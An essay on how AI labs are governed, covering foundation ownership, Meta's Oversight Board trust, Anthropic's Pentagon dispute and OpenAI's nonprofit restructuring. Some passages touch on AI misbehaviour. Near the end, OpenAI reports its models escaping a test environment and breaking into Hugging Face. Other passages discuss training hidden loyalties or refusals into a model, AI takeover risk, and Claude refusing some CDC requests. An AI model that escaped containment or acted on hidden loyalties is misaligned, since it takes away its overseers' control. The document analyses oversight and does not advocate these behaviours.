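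Thomsen and colleagues tracked 394 foundation-owned Danish companies from 2003 to 2012 and compared them with other Danish companies, about 50,000 each year. Using the Kaplan–Meier method, which accounts for companies still in business when the data end, they estimated a 30 percent chance of lasting beyond 40 years for foundation-owned companies and a 10 percent chance for the others. The largest owner's stake also fluctuated less in the foundation-owned group.

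This comparison favors foundation-owned companies because a founder typically creates the foundation some 30 years after starting the company, so businesses that failed early could not be counted as foundation-owned. That does not explain the whole gap, because it continues among older companies. Of those that reached age 30, about 30 percent of the foundation-owned ones were gone by age 60, compared with 80 percent of the rest. But founders may also choose foundation ownership for companies that are already stable. And foundation-owned companies did not close or disappear into mergers significantly less often than family-owned ones, so part of the effect may come from having any committed owner.

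The more serious limit for an AI lab is that the study measured whether companies and their owners lasted, and a company can last a century even if its foundation never stops a manager from doing anything.

Danish foundations also have legal safeguards that a Delaware trust lacks. *The Charters of Industrial Foundations* (Thomsen and Degn, 2014) describes the Danish law due to take effect in January 2015. A foundation's board can propose a change to the charter, but a public authority must approve it, and a change of purpose needs separate permission from the Ministry of Justice. Executives of the company cannot chair the foundation's board and, apart from some older charters, cannot appoint its members. Denmark's record is therefore good evidence that private commitment works when a statute supports it, but much weaker evidence that it works alone.

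Even the charters of foundations that own companies can change. Thomsen and Degn compared the 2010 and 2014 versions of 118 charters and found them mostly stable, but some foundations had dropped a ban on selling their company, and more had gained an explicit right to sell. At the time, the Novo Nordisk Foundation had to keep a voting majority in Novo Nordisk. The Carlsberg Foundation had to own 51 percent of Carlsberg's share capital, but could own less if the company's interests required it. Both foundations helped fund the research project behind the paper.

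Other countries offer less legal support. According to the European Law Institute's *European Enterprise Foundation Model Law* (2025), most European countries permit foundations to own companies, but very few have a law written for such foundations. It proposes one under which a public agency or a court would supervise them, though legislators could choose a lighter version. Thomsen co-wrote the model law, and the Novo Nordisk Foundation helped to pay for it.

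### The trust behind Meta's Oversight Board

In October 2019 Facebook, now Meta, created a purpose trust under the same Delaware statute as Anthropic's. The trust was created to fund the Oversight Board, a panel that reviews the company's decisions about posts on its platforms. The Oversight Board (2019) publishes the trust deed with its later amendments. Under the deed, Meta cannot revoke the trust. The individual trustees can amend the deed only with Meta's consent, and Meta cannot amend it alone.

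The Oversight Board's *Deed of Amendment* (2023) replaced the whole clause that states the trust's purpose. All six individual trustees signed it on August 3, 2023, with the consent of Meta and the trust company that administers the money. The new clause covers decisions about content on "one or more online platforms", including Facebook and Instagram, and lets the trust support other bodies that future regulation may call for. The trustees may amend the trust's terms only as far as they think necessary or advisable for carrying out its purpose, but they used that power to rewrite the purpose, and the terms did not require them to ask a court.

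The trustees and Meta restated the deed in June 2025 and amended it again that December. Together, these revisions changed who holds power over the trust.

| Question | Deed of August 2023 | Deed of December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Who must agree to an amendment? | The trustees, Meta and the trust company | The trustees and Meta; the trust company only if its own duties grow |
| How many individual trustees can serve? | 3 to 11 | 3 to 6 |
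| When can Meta make a trustee resign without cause? | During about six months around the end of a term | In the last six months of a term, and apparently the first twelve of the next |
| Who else can remove a trustee without cause? | The trust company, with the other trustees' consent | A majority of the trustees |

A trustee's second and later terms each run three years. If the longer window is twelve months, Meta can dismiss a returning trustee without cause during 18 of those 36 months. Meta also appoints the trustees and decides whether to give the trust more money. The 2023 deed had two exceptions to the rule that nobody is required to add funds, and the current deed keeps only one, for certain insurance premiums.

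The trustees agreed to every change, and nothing in the deeds suggests that Meta forced them. But a trustee who expects to need Meta's approval for another term, and Meta's money for the trust, has good reasons to agree. The deed lets the trustees veto amendments but leaves Meta a great deal of influence over who the trustees are. The trust company was never a very independent check either, since Meta picks its successor.

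### Locking in the wrong people

A founder can avoid Meta's arrangement by letting the guardians choose their own successors, as Anthropic did. Critics, including Fried and Reiter, who complain about "self-appointed individuals", reply that this can lock in the wrong people. For an AI lab, it would be worse if an insider used the same tools to become impossible to remove.

Hansmann and Thomsen note that foundation ownership has often entrenched managers, most clearly in the Netherlands. They contrast this with Denmark, where most of the donors are long dead and did not set up foundations as a cheap way to keep their own jobs. AI labs are closer to the Dutch cases in this respect, because their founders are usually still running the company when they design its trust. Anthropic's board also chose the first trustees.

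Defenders answer that a founder can keep the guardians separate from the executives. The Royal Danish Academy of Sciences appoints the whole board of the Carlsberg Foundation, so neither the brewer's managers nor the sitting board members choose their successors. Hansmann and Thomsen scored 110 foundations on how strongly their rules encouraged directors to judge the company as an owner would, and companies under higher-scoring foundations performed better. The data did not show whether those directors were harder for managers to win over or identified more with the founder's wishes.

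Self-appointing boards can respond to problems. Thomsen and colleagues found that after a year of losses, more managers left foundation-owned companies than family-owned ones, which suggests that the foundations reacted quickly to failure. But losses appear in the accounts, while an executive who quietly used a lab's model to gather personal power might be running a very profitable company. The Danish studies offer no evidence on whether a foundation would notice. To catch and stop this, trustees need to know who is using the model and for what, and they need the power to remove people.

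Shares with ten votes each protect a founder's control, but founders can also entrench a rule that binds whoever is in charge, including themselves. One example is an 85 percent threshold for changing a two-person rule on access to the model weights.

### The override that designers leave themselves

Designers of corporate structures who praise commitment tend to keep a way out of it. Meta kept the power to approve amendments and its power over appointments. The Carlsberg Foundation's ownership rule had an exception. Anthropic kept an override for stockholders, so if enough of them agree, they can change the trust that was meant to resist them.

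Anthropic defended the override on the grounds that the trust is an experiment and "it is also rare to get something like this right on the first try". It wanted the structure to resist "end runs while the stakes are high" but still be open to correction, so the supermajority of stockholders needed to override the trust rose as the trust gained power over the board. The risk of early mistakes, such as a badly drafted clause or an unsuitable trustee, is a fair reason for an override. It is less convincing for a mature company, where stockholders are most likely to unite against the trust when safety is costing them the most money. An override that expired after a few years would fit the stated reason better than one that only gets harder to use.

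Removing the override would make the problem of bad guardians worse, because nobody could correct them. Who holds the override therefore matters more than whether one exists. Anthropic gave it to stockholders, who gain financially if the trust yields. In Denmark, a foundation's board must persuade a public authority that has no stake in the company. A founder in Delaware can copy that arrangement only by finding a public official willing to take the job.

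## The view that private ownership checks the state

Supporters of the first two views think a public authority is the best holder of a veto over a lab. Supporters of a third view question whether the state deserves that trust. They argue that legal limits on military power also break down, as civilian custody of nuclear weapons did in the 1950s, so the comparison with the military makes statutes look more reliable than they are. They add that the state may be the most dangerous user of AI, and that a lab outside the state can refuse to help it.

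### Three legal limits under pressure

On February 21, 2025, President Donald Trump fired General Charles Q. Brown Jr., the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, less than halfway through a four-year term. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced the same evening that he was also replacing the Navy's top admiral, the Air Force's vice chief of staff, and the judge advocates general of the Army, Navy and Air Force. Judge advocates general are the services' most senior lawyers, and their staff tell commanders which orders are lawful. Congress has barred Defense Department officials from interfering with that advice, but a president can still replace the people who give it.

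The law also reserves the chairman's post for officers who have led a service or a combatant command, or served as vice chairman. Trump used its national-interest waiver to nominate Dan Caine, a retired three-star general who had held none of these posts. But the Senate still had to confirm Caine, which it did by 60 votes to 25 in April 2025. The fired officers also kept their commissions, because in peacetime a president generally cannot dismiss an officer from the armed forces without a court-martial.

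The National Guard cases tested an emergency power. Governors normally command their states' Guard troops, but a federal statute lets the president take them over during an invasion or a rebellion, or when "the regular forces" cannot execute the laws. Trump used the statute on June 7, 2025, to send California's Guard to Los Angeles, where people were protesting immigration raids. Five days later Judge Charles Breyer ordered him to return the troops to the governor, but an appeals court suspended the order the same day. In September, after most of the troops had gone home, Breyer also ruled that the government had broken the Posse Comitatus Act, which bars soldiers from enforcing civilian law without authorization. The appeals court put that ruling on hold too.

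Trump used the same statute to call up the Illinois Guard in early October, and within a week Judge April Perry blocked its deployment in the Chicago area. This time the appeals court kept the deployment blocked. On December 23 the Supreme Court, in *Trump v. Illinois*, refused to let it go ahead. The Court read "the regular forces" as the standing military, so the statute probably applies only where soldiers could lawfully enforce the law, and the government had not shown that they could. About a week later, Trump announced that he was withdrawing the Guard from Chicago, Los Angeles and Portland. The statutory limit had taken effect within days in Chicago but only after more than six months in Los Angeles. The Court left open what a president could do under the Insurrection Act, an older and broader law.

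The War Powers Resolution of 1973 was the least effective of these laws. It requires a president to end "hostilities" within 60 days of reporting them to Congress, unless Congress authorizes them. In September 2025 the military began sinking boats that the government accused of carrying drugs from Latin America. When the 60 days ran out in early November, the administration told members of Congress that the strikes did not count as hostilities because they put no American troops in danger. The Obama administration had made a similar argument about bombing Libya in 2011. The strikes continued, and that fall the Senate rejected two resolutions to limit the use of force in the region.

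These cases support the claim that statutes erode, but limits held up better when someone outside the executive branch had to act than when the executive branch could interpret them alone. The Senate had to act in Caine's case, and the courts did in Illinois. This pattern fits the critics' argument about labs. Trump could remove the chairman at will but needed the Senate's consent to install a successor, whereas the chief executive with 510 votes could replace the board without anyone's consent.

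### The two limits Anthropic would not drop

The best test of a lab's power to refuse the state is the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon, which the administration calls the Department of War. Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) sets out the undisputed facts.

Defense and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon gave the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for military users were looser than its commercial ones and allowed, for example, offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. But they always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which an AI could choose a target and fire without a human decision.

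In the fall of 2025, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to replace its restrictions with a clause that allowed "all lawful uses". The company agreed to drop most of them but kept the two on autonomous killing and surveillance. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, told officials that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing, where a mistake could be grave. On surveillance, the company argued that AI makes possible practices that existing law was not written to address. This argument matters to the third view because it means that a lawful use could still be an abuse. In a January 2026 essay, Amodei also publicly called for firm limits on AI abuses within democracies.

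Hegseth met Amodei on February 24, 2026. He called Anthropic's concerns understandable but said that the Pentagon had many other suppliers who had never raised them. If Anthropic did not accept the clause by 5 p.m. on February 27, he said, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without restrictions. Lin later pointed out that the first threat implied the company was a danger to national security, while the second implied it was essential.

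Anthropic refused on February 26. The next day Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor, supplier or partner could do any business with the company. He accused it of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military".

Hegseth made the designation formal on March 3. It was the first applied to an American company, according to Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026). Yet on March 4 Emil Michael, the under secretary whose memo justified the designation, emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to agreeing on contract language.

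### Two laws and two rulings

Hegseth relied on two statutes, and different courts review decisions under them, so Anthropic filed two cases on March 9.

| Question | Section 3252 of title 10 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Who can pose the risk? | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What might they do? | Sabotage a system, maliciously add unwanted functions or otherwise subvert it | Sabotage a product, maliciously add unwanted functions, extract data or otherwise manipulate it |
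| Which court ruled? | Federal district court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. |
| What did it decide? | Unlawful, August 27, 2026 | Lawful by 2–1, September 25, 2026 |
| Where did the case stand in November 2026? | Designation set aside; an appeal expected | Exclusion in force; Anthropic seeking a rehearing |

In California, Lin suspended the government's measures on March 26 and ruled against most of them in August. She found that officials had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism, and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. She also held that section 3252 covers covert acts such as hacking, and that a supplier does not become an adversary by openly insisting on contract terms. Her ruling left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier.

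The case is also evidence of how statutes erode. Hegseth announced a ban on all business between military contractors and Anthropic, which the government conceded had no statutory basis. The ban stood for 27 days before Lin suspended it. In that time, law firms warned clients about working with Anthropic, and more than a hundred of its business customers asked what the government's measures meant for them. Section 3252 also required Hegseth to tell Congress which milder measures he had considered, but he sent six identical letters that discussed none. By the March hearing, the Justice Department was describing a much narrower rule. Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”* reports that the department told the court contractors could still use Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon.

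The Washington court was more deferential from the start, refusing on April 8 to suspend the exclusion while it heard the case. According to Clearinghouse's case summary, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed a contained financial loss to one company against having courts manage military technology during an active conflict. In its final ruling, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit held that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic because the company rejected an essential contract term, not because it supported AI regulation. That contradicts Lin's finding about motive.

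The California ruling does not bind the Washington court, and the 2018 act is broader than section 3252, so the exclusion remained in force. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026), on November 20, Morse expected the court to agree, because it had reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018. The government was expected to appeal Lin's decision, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026).

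### The government's case

The government makes an argument about authority and another about security.

Hegseth wrote that the president and the American people would decide what the armed forces do, "not unelected tech executives". Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, who filed a brief for the government in Washington, made a more moderate argument. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) wrote that a company may criticize the government and decline its business, but that the military faces real uncertainty when the supplier of a critical system reserves control over lawful uses of it. A tank manufacturer doesn't get to approve the missions on which the Army uses its tanks. If every supplier attached its own conditions, commanders would have to check each supplier's rules before they could act, and voters could not remove the people who wrote them.

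Anthropic answered that it had never objected to a particular operation and accepted that the Pentagon makes military decisions. But Michael said in a court declaration that in December 2025 company leaders had offered to consider exceptions to one of the limits if the Pentagon phoned for permission when it needed one. An officer in the middle of an operation could reasonably find that unacceptable. The arrangement would have loosened the rule in the contract, but it would also have given a private company a small part in the chain of command.

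The security argument is about Anthropic's influence over the model itself. Besides writing terms of use, the company trains Claude to follow a set of principles and to refuse some tasks, such as helping to make biological weapons. The D.C. Circuit noted that such restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked. Michael warned in the memo that the Pentagon would depend on "a black box controlled by a hostile party", which might change how the model behaved during a war.

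The court records contain two incidents relevant to this fear, and neither is strong evidence of sabotage. In 2025 Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The agency was using the commercial model, and Anthropic worked with it to fix the problem. The second incident concerned the operation on January 3, 2026, that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) cites press reports that Anthropic had raised concerns with the contractor Palantir about Claude's role. Amodei told the Pentagon before the designation that the company had no objection to that use, and Michael identified nothing Anthropic had done to stop it.

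Lin also found that Anthropic cannot access, change or shut down a copy of Claude once the Pentagon has installed it. The government stopped defending its claim about a back door. Each new version is delivered as a separate model, and the Pentagon and its cloud providers test it before use.

The Washington court thought this missed the larger problem, which was that the military will need newer models and the company shapes each one through training. A supplier with strong views about war can train them into a model without a back door, and testers may not find every case in which the model will refuse or hold back. The majority accepted that Anthropic had noble intentions but held that the 2018 act "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting, read the act as covering deceptive conduct, not a contractor's open enforcement of limits. She warned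 that the next supplier would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

The security argument is a strong reason for the government to buy from another company, but a much weaker reason to forbid military contractors from dealing with Anthropic at all. The government further weakened the case for a ban in April 2026, when White House officials were discussing joint work with Anthropic on its new Mythos model, which the National Security Agency had reportedly begun to use.

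### What a lab's refusal can and cannot stop

Anthropic kept its two limits under severe pressure, which is evidence for the view that private ownership checks the state. The company estimated that the government's measures could cost it several billion dollars of revenue in 2026, at least ten times the value of the Pentagon agreement. A smaller lab, or one with less revenue from other customers, might have given in.

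But a lab can refuse the Pentagon without stopping it. Hegseth said he had other suppliers, and OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon the same day the government cut Anthropic off. The Army, by contrast, can't get its funding elsewhere if Congress refuses to provide it. One lab's refusal matters most if its model is far better than the others or if its rivals refuse too. Employees of OpenAI and Google did file a brief supporting Anthropic, though in a personal capacity.

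The refusal also rested on rules that Anthropic could change. The limits were terms in a usage policy, which Lin's order describes as purely contractual. Anthropic could not enforce them by technical means or see how the Pentagon used the model. The company had already agreed to remove most of its other restrictions within a few months. Lin's account describes Amodei negotiating and announcing the refusal but mentions no charter clause that required him to do so. A different chief executive, or the same one facing a larger loss, could accept the Pentagon's clause. A statute against mass surveillance would make the limit on surveillance depend much less on the company's willingness to refuse.

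Another objection is that no voter chose Amodei. This is a serious objection to a company that directs military operations, but less so to one that declines to sell to the government. Private citizens and firms often refuse government work, and elected officials can turn to someone else. The objection gets stronger as a lab becomes harder to replace. If only one company had a model good enough to defend the country's networks, its refusal would amount to a decision about national defense.

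The two halves of the third view also conflict. Anthropic could hold out partly because a judge enforced the First Amendment, the right to a hearing and the limits in a procurement statute. If law is as weak against a determined president as the first half suggests, it cannot reliably protect a private company either. Hegseth's threat to use the Defense Production Act shows how the state might try to take what a lab refuses to sell.

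A lab that can resist the state may still be vulnerable to its own insiders. The government feared that Anthropic could secretly alter Claude's behavior before delivery to suit the company's moral judgments. No evidence suggests that Anthropic has done this, but anyone who controlled training would have that ability, including an executive who wanted a model loyal to one person. The Pentagon tests the copies it receives, using systems that Anthropic can't access, but those tests don't cover a model that the lab runs only for itself.

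Independence from the state can even protect an insider from investigation, since a company that is good at resisting officials may resist investigators too. The view that private ownership checks the state also assumes that the lab's leaders and the government's leaders want different things. If a president and a chief executive were allies, neither would have a reason to refuse the other.

### Evidence on which danger is larger

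Many governments have turned soldiers or surveillance against their own citizens, while no AI lab insider is known to have seized political power. This is a reason to worry more about the state. But frontier labs are only a few years old, and outsiders rarely see who uses their strongest models, so the lack of known cases is weak evidence about what an insider could do.

Private ownership was a weak check on the state in this case if another lab supplied AI for the surveillance or weapons uses that Anthropic refused, and the Pentagon's work continued with little delay. It was a strong check if several labs kept similar limits and the Pentagon gave up those uses. The contracts and records of use would show what happened, but much of that material is likely to be secret.

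Controlled exercises could measure the danger from insiders. An outside team might ask a lab's executive to try to train a hidden loyalty into a model, or to run the strongest internal model without a colleague's approval. The team would record how many people had to cooperate and how long it took anyone to notice. It could then run a matching exercise in an intelligence agency or a military command. If the executive needed two helpers and the commander needed two hundred, the lab would be the more urgent problem, even if governments have a worse historical record.

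The time it takes to reverse an abuse also matters. Courts took 27 days to suspend Hegseth's ban on contractors, and the Guard deployment in Los Angeles lasted more than six months. Both actions were public from the first day, so somebody could sue. An insider's misuse of a model might leave no public trace. Even when xAI gave up its status as a benefit corporation, a change on the public record, it went unreported for months.

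## What it took to change the nonprofit's control of OpenAI

xAI gave up its public benefit status without needing the consent of anyone outside the company. OpenAI's leaders had a much harder time when they tried to end a nonprofit's control of their company. The attorneys general of Delaware and California spent about a year reviewing the change, and the nonprofit kept its power to appoint the directors. OpenAI had started as a charity, and state officials have powers over charities that they don't have over ordinary companies.

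### A charity builds a company, 2015 to 2019

Elon Musk, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever founded OpenAI in December 2015. Its Delaware charter, which it included when it registered as a charity in California (OpenAI, 2017), set it up as a "non-stock corporation". It had no stockholders, so its directors held all the power, and they had to serve its mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most human work, benefits all of humanity. Delaware's attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries (Delaware Department of Justice, *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization*, 2025), which in OpenAI's case means everyone.

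The U.S. District Court's *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), written by Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers in Musk's later lawsuit against the company, describes what happened next. By 2017 the founders thought that AGI would take more money than donors would give. Musk wanted to attach OpenAI to Tesla, while the others leaned toward a for-profit affiliate. Altman and Brockman assured Musk that they wanted to keep the nonprofit. That November, Brockman wrote in his private notes that he "cannot say that we are committed to the non-profit". Musk left the board in February 2018.

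In March 2019 OpenAI announced a for-profit subsidiary that the nonprofit would control and whose investors and employees could earn only a capped return. The nonprofit then moved all its employees and "substantially all" of its intellectual property into the subsidiary. Gonzalez Rogers mentions no regulator or judge who had to approve this. The nonprofit's board still had final legal authority, but the staff now worked for a company that had promised returns to investors.

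The profit cap was also negotiable. Microsoft invested $1 billion in 2019 and could earn up to $20 billion on it. When it agreed in January 2023 to invest another $10 billion, it got the right to earn up to $60 billion, and that cap was due to rise by 20 percent a year from 2025. After ten increases, the cap would have passed $370 billion.

In February 2022, before ChatGPT existed, Altman shared plans with Microsoft that included removing the nonprofit "from formal control". Investors had a further reason to want the nonprofit removed from control after its board dismissed Altman in November 2023 and then took him back.

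### The plan to end nonprofit control

Under the plan OpenAI published in December 2024, a new public benefit corporation would run the business, while the nonprofit would hire staff for charitable work in fields such as health care and education. Not For Private Gain notes that the nonprofit would have had no more say over the company than any other minority stockholder, and that press reports valued its stake at about $30 billion. OpenAI argued that the company's success would leave the nonprofit better funded and better able to pursue the mission.

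The plan would have ended the attorneys general's oversight of OpenAI's business as well as the nonprofit's control of it. Attorneys general supervise charities, and they could oversee the business only because a charity controlled it. Under the plan, only stockholders could have sued the company for neglecting its mission.

The nonprofit's board could formally approve the plan, and Microsoft had to agree on what it would get in place of its profit rights. But control of a leading AI company was probably the nonprofit's most valuable asset, and a charity's directors may not trade its assets for something that doesn't serve its purpose. If the price was too low or the trade hurt the mission, the attorney general of Delaware or California could go to court. Delaware's Kathy Jennings had opened a review on October 9, 2024, after news of the plan leaked, and worked with California's Rob Bonta.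 Campaigners urged both to refuse any deal of this kind. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* argued that control mattered so much to the mission that giving it up would breach the directors' duties and OpenAI's charter.

In March 2025, Judge Gonzalez Rogers denied Musk's request to freeze the plan before trial. But she added to the pressure by saying that if his donations had created a charitable trust, the balance "would certainly tip toward plaintiffs". Fortune (2025) read this as a strong sign that she would be inclined to block the change in that case.

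On May 5, 2025, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control. In a letter to Bonta's office that month, OpenAI (2025) said that the board had decided this after talking with civic leaders and both attorneys general. Campaigners were only partly satisfied. In a follow-up letter, Not For Private Gain pointed out that OpenAI's existing operating agreement put the mission before everything else, whereas the directors of a PBC would normally only have to balance it against profit. A nonprofit could therefore appoint every director of a PBC whose board had no duty to put the mission first.

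### Who can change what now

The new structure took effect on October 28, 2025. The business became OpenAI Group PBC, and the nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the Foundation held 26 percent of the shares (worth about $130 billion), Microsoft roughly 27 percent, and employees and other investors the remaining 47 percent.

The Foundation controls OpenAI through its Class N stock, which only it holds, rather than through its 26 percent stake. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) sets out what the Class N holder can do. Delaware Attorney General Kathy Jennings obtained largely the same commitments in return for formally stating that she did not object to the restructuring.

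| Change | Who must agree | What California's attorney general learns beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Appoint a director of the company | The Foundation's board | Nothing |
| Remove a director of the company | The Foundation's board, or stockholders with two-thirds of the votes | Nothing |
| Change the mission in the company's charter | The company, with the Foundation's written approval | 21 days' notice |
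| Reduce the rights of Class N stock | The company, with the Foundation's written approval | 21 days' notice |
| Hand control of the company to someone else | The company, with the Foundation's written approval | 21 days' notice |
| Change the safety committee's authority | The Foundation's board | Advance notice of material changes |
| Give up the Class N stock | The Foundation's board | Probably 21 days' notice, as a change of control |

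Other stockholders cannot take away the Foundation's rights by outvoting it. The memorandum requires the Foundation's approval for changes to those rights, including changes made "by way of merger or otherwise". The Foundation must also approve most new kinds of stock whose holders could vote on directors.

Stockholders can remove directors, but the charter makes this hard. They need two-thirds of the votes and, as Not For Private Gain reports from the charter, cannot remove more than a third of the board in any twelve months. If every share carries one vote and the Foundation opposes a removal, the other holders have 74 percent of the votes and need about 67, so they must have Microsoft's 27 percent and about 40 of the remaining 47. On a board of nine, they could remove three directors in a year, but the Foundation would pick all three replacements.

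The attorneys general also dealt with part of the campaigners' complaint about directors' duties. On safety and security issues, the company's directors must consider only the mission and "may not consider the pecuniary interests of stockholders". The company can't delete this rule without the Foundation's approval, because it is in the article of the charter that states the public benefit. On everything else, including lobbying, directors may balance the mission against profit.

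The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require the company to reduce a risk, "up to and including halting the release of models", even if a model passes the company's own risk thresholds. The company also had to sign a contract that gives the committee an approval right over its safety and security actions. Halting a release would not stop an executive from misusing an unreleased model inside the company. The approval right may extend to internal use, since the committee also oversees model development, but outsiders can't check because OpenAI has published neither the contract nor the September 2024 board resolution that defines the committee's authority.

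The attorneys general can't veto anything in the table. They get time to investigate, and in California the Foundation pays for the investigation. To block something, they would then have to persuade the Foundation or go to court. California's agreement has no end date, and both sides must consent in writing to end it. Bonta was concerned with more than the mission. OpenAI's first promise in the memorandum is to keep both headquarters in California, and the opening paragraphs mention jobs and tax revenue.

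### What the nonprofit lost

The result is much closer to the old structure than the December 2024 plan was, but the nonprofit still gave up a good deal.

| Question | Capped-profit company, from 2019 | Plan of December 2024 | Since October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What power did the nonprofit have? | Control of management | That of a minority stockholder | Appointing directors, and approval on safety and security |
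| Did the mission come before profit? | Yes | No | On safety and security only |
| Would the nonprofit govern AGI? | Yes | No | Only through the powers above |
| Who got profits above the caps? | The nonprofit | All stockholders, once OpenAI dropped the caps | All stockholders |
| Could attorneys general oversee the business? | Yes, through the nonprofit | Hardly at all | Yes, through the nonprofit's remaining powers and the agreements |

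The nonprofit's most serious loss concerns AGI. Under the old terms, Microsoft's rights did not extend to AGI, so the nonprofit could have kept such a system off the market. Microsoft now has access to OpenAI's models through 2032, regardless of their capabilities, according to Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*. OpenAI could also previously declare on its own that it had reached AGI, but an independent panel must now verify the claim.

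People also disagree about whether the nonprofit got a fair price. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, whom Transformer cites, thought a fair deal would have left it with more than half of the company. OpenAI replies that the Foundation also holds a warrant, a right to receive more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. OpenAI has not said how many shares. Not For Private Gain worries that the warrant gives the Foundation a reason to favor speed when its safety committee ought to be cautious.

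The OpenAI Charter, a statement of principles separate from the company's legal charter, commits OpenAI to stop competing with a safety-conscious rival that comes close to building AGI first, and to help that rival instead. In the agreements, the company promised to publish these principles and use them to carry out the mission. That promise is weaker than it looks, because the commitment to stop competing and help the rival is not in the legal charter.

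### Two boards with almost the same members

Every safeguard in the memorandum depends on the Foundation's board being willing to refuse the company something, but in October 2025 seven of the board's eight directors, including Altman, also sat on the company's board. OpenAI defended the overlap as a way "to avoid fragmented governance", which is a sensible aim for a business, but dividing power requires some fragmentation.

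The exception was Zico Kolter, who directs the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University. When he joined the board in 2024, OpenAI placed him on a safety committee that still included Altman. Altman left the committee that September (Morris, 2024, *Sam Altman is off of OpenAI's new safety board*). Kolter was already chair of the committee when OpenAI reached its agreements with the attorneys general, which kept him in that post. The agreements bar the chair from sitting on the company's board but let him observe its meetings and see its papers.

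OpenAI also had until late October 2026 to find a second director who would serve only the Foundation. In July it appointed David Vélez and Robin Vince to both boards. In September the Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, who led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and then founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit. Christiano sits on the safety committee and is a nonvoting observer on the company's board.

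Delaware required two directors who serve only the Foundation, and this appointment meets that condition. California's text includes a promise that a "current" director would serve only the Foundation, so a strict reader could say that one of the October 2025 directors should have left the company's board instead. Unless another director has left, the Foundation now has eleven directors, nine of whom also sit on the company's board.

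Christiano may be willing to oppose the company. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level, and that his joining did not endorse OpenAI's safety practices. *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) reported that in November he said labs should stop some of their work on algorithms "right now" and that he put the risk of an AI takeover the following year at about 10 percent. But he and Kolter have only two of the eleven votes on the full board, and OpenAI has not said whether research on algorithms counts as a safety and security issue that the committee can block.

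The company's managers may also have become harder to remove. Shopifreaks' *OpenAI changed its bylaws in 2025* (2026) reports an analysis by David Schizer, a Columbia law professor who testified for Musk. According to Schizer, dismissing the chief executive used to take a simple majority of the nonprofit's board but now takes two-thirds of the company's non-employee directors. If the company has eight such directors, three of them can block Altman's dismissal. The Foundation could get around this by replacing company directors first, but its own board is made up mostly of the same people.

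### Readings of the outcome

Jennings said the new structure "requires primacy for safety and security". Senator Chris Coons, also of Delaware, welcomed the deal, saying it kept a nonprofit in control and gave OpenAI the flexibility to compete (Office of Senator Chris Coons, *Senator Coons statement on Delaware agreement with OpenAI*, 2025). OpenAI calls the structure the strongest mission-focused governance in the industry.

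Critics think the Foundation's control exists mainly on paper. Before the deal, the consumer group Public Citizen's *Letter to AG Bonta and AG Jennings* argued that OpenAI had been functioning as a for-profit since at least November 2023. The University of Western Australia's *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost* calls the result "a profit-seeking enterprise with a charitable shareholder". Not For Private Gain argues that if most Foundation directors are loyal to the company, their power to hire and fire its directors mainly protects the incumbents against large stockholders such as Microsoft. On this reading, the incumbents had their own reasons to keep the nonprofit in charge. The group cites a February 2025 Financial Times report that OpenAI was considering special voting rights for the nonprofit to fend off a takeover bid by Musk.

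Testimony from May 2026 gives some evidence of how the Foundation has used its powers. Kolter said that the safety committee had twice formally asked for a model's release to be delayed, had caused other delays by requesting more data, and had met no resistance. A committee that existed only for show would have done less, although nobody outside OpenAI knows which models he meant or how long the delays lasted.

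Not For Private Gain (2026) found no sign that the nonprofit had its own chief executive or any staff dedicated to overseeing the company. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the company was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization". In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into another AI company, Hugging Face. OpenAI said that the committee would oversee the investigation, but did not say whether the committee had known about earlier warning signs. Part-time directors can do little with a veto if they learn about a problem only after it has happened.

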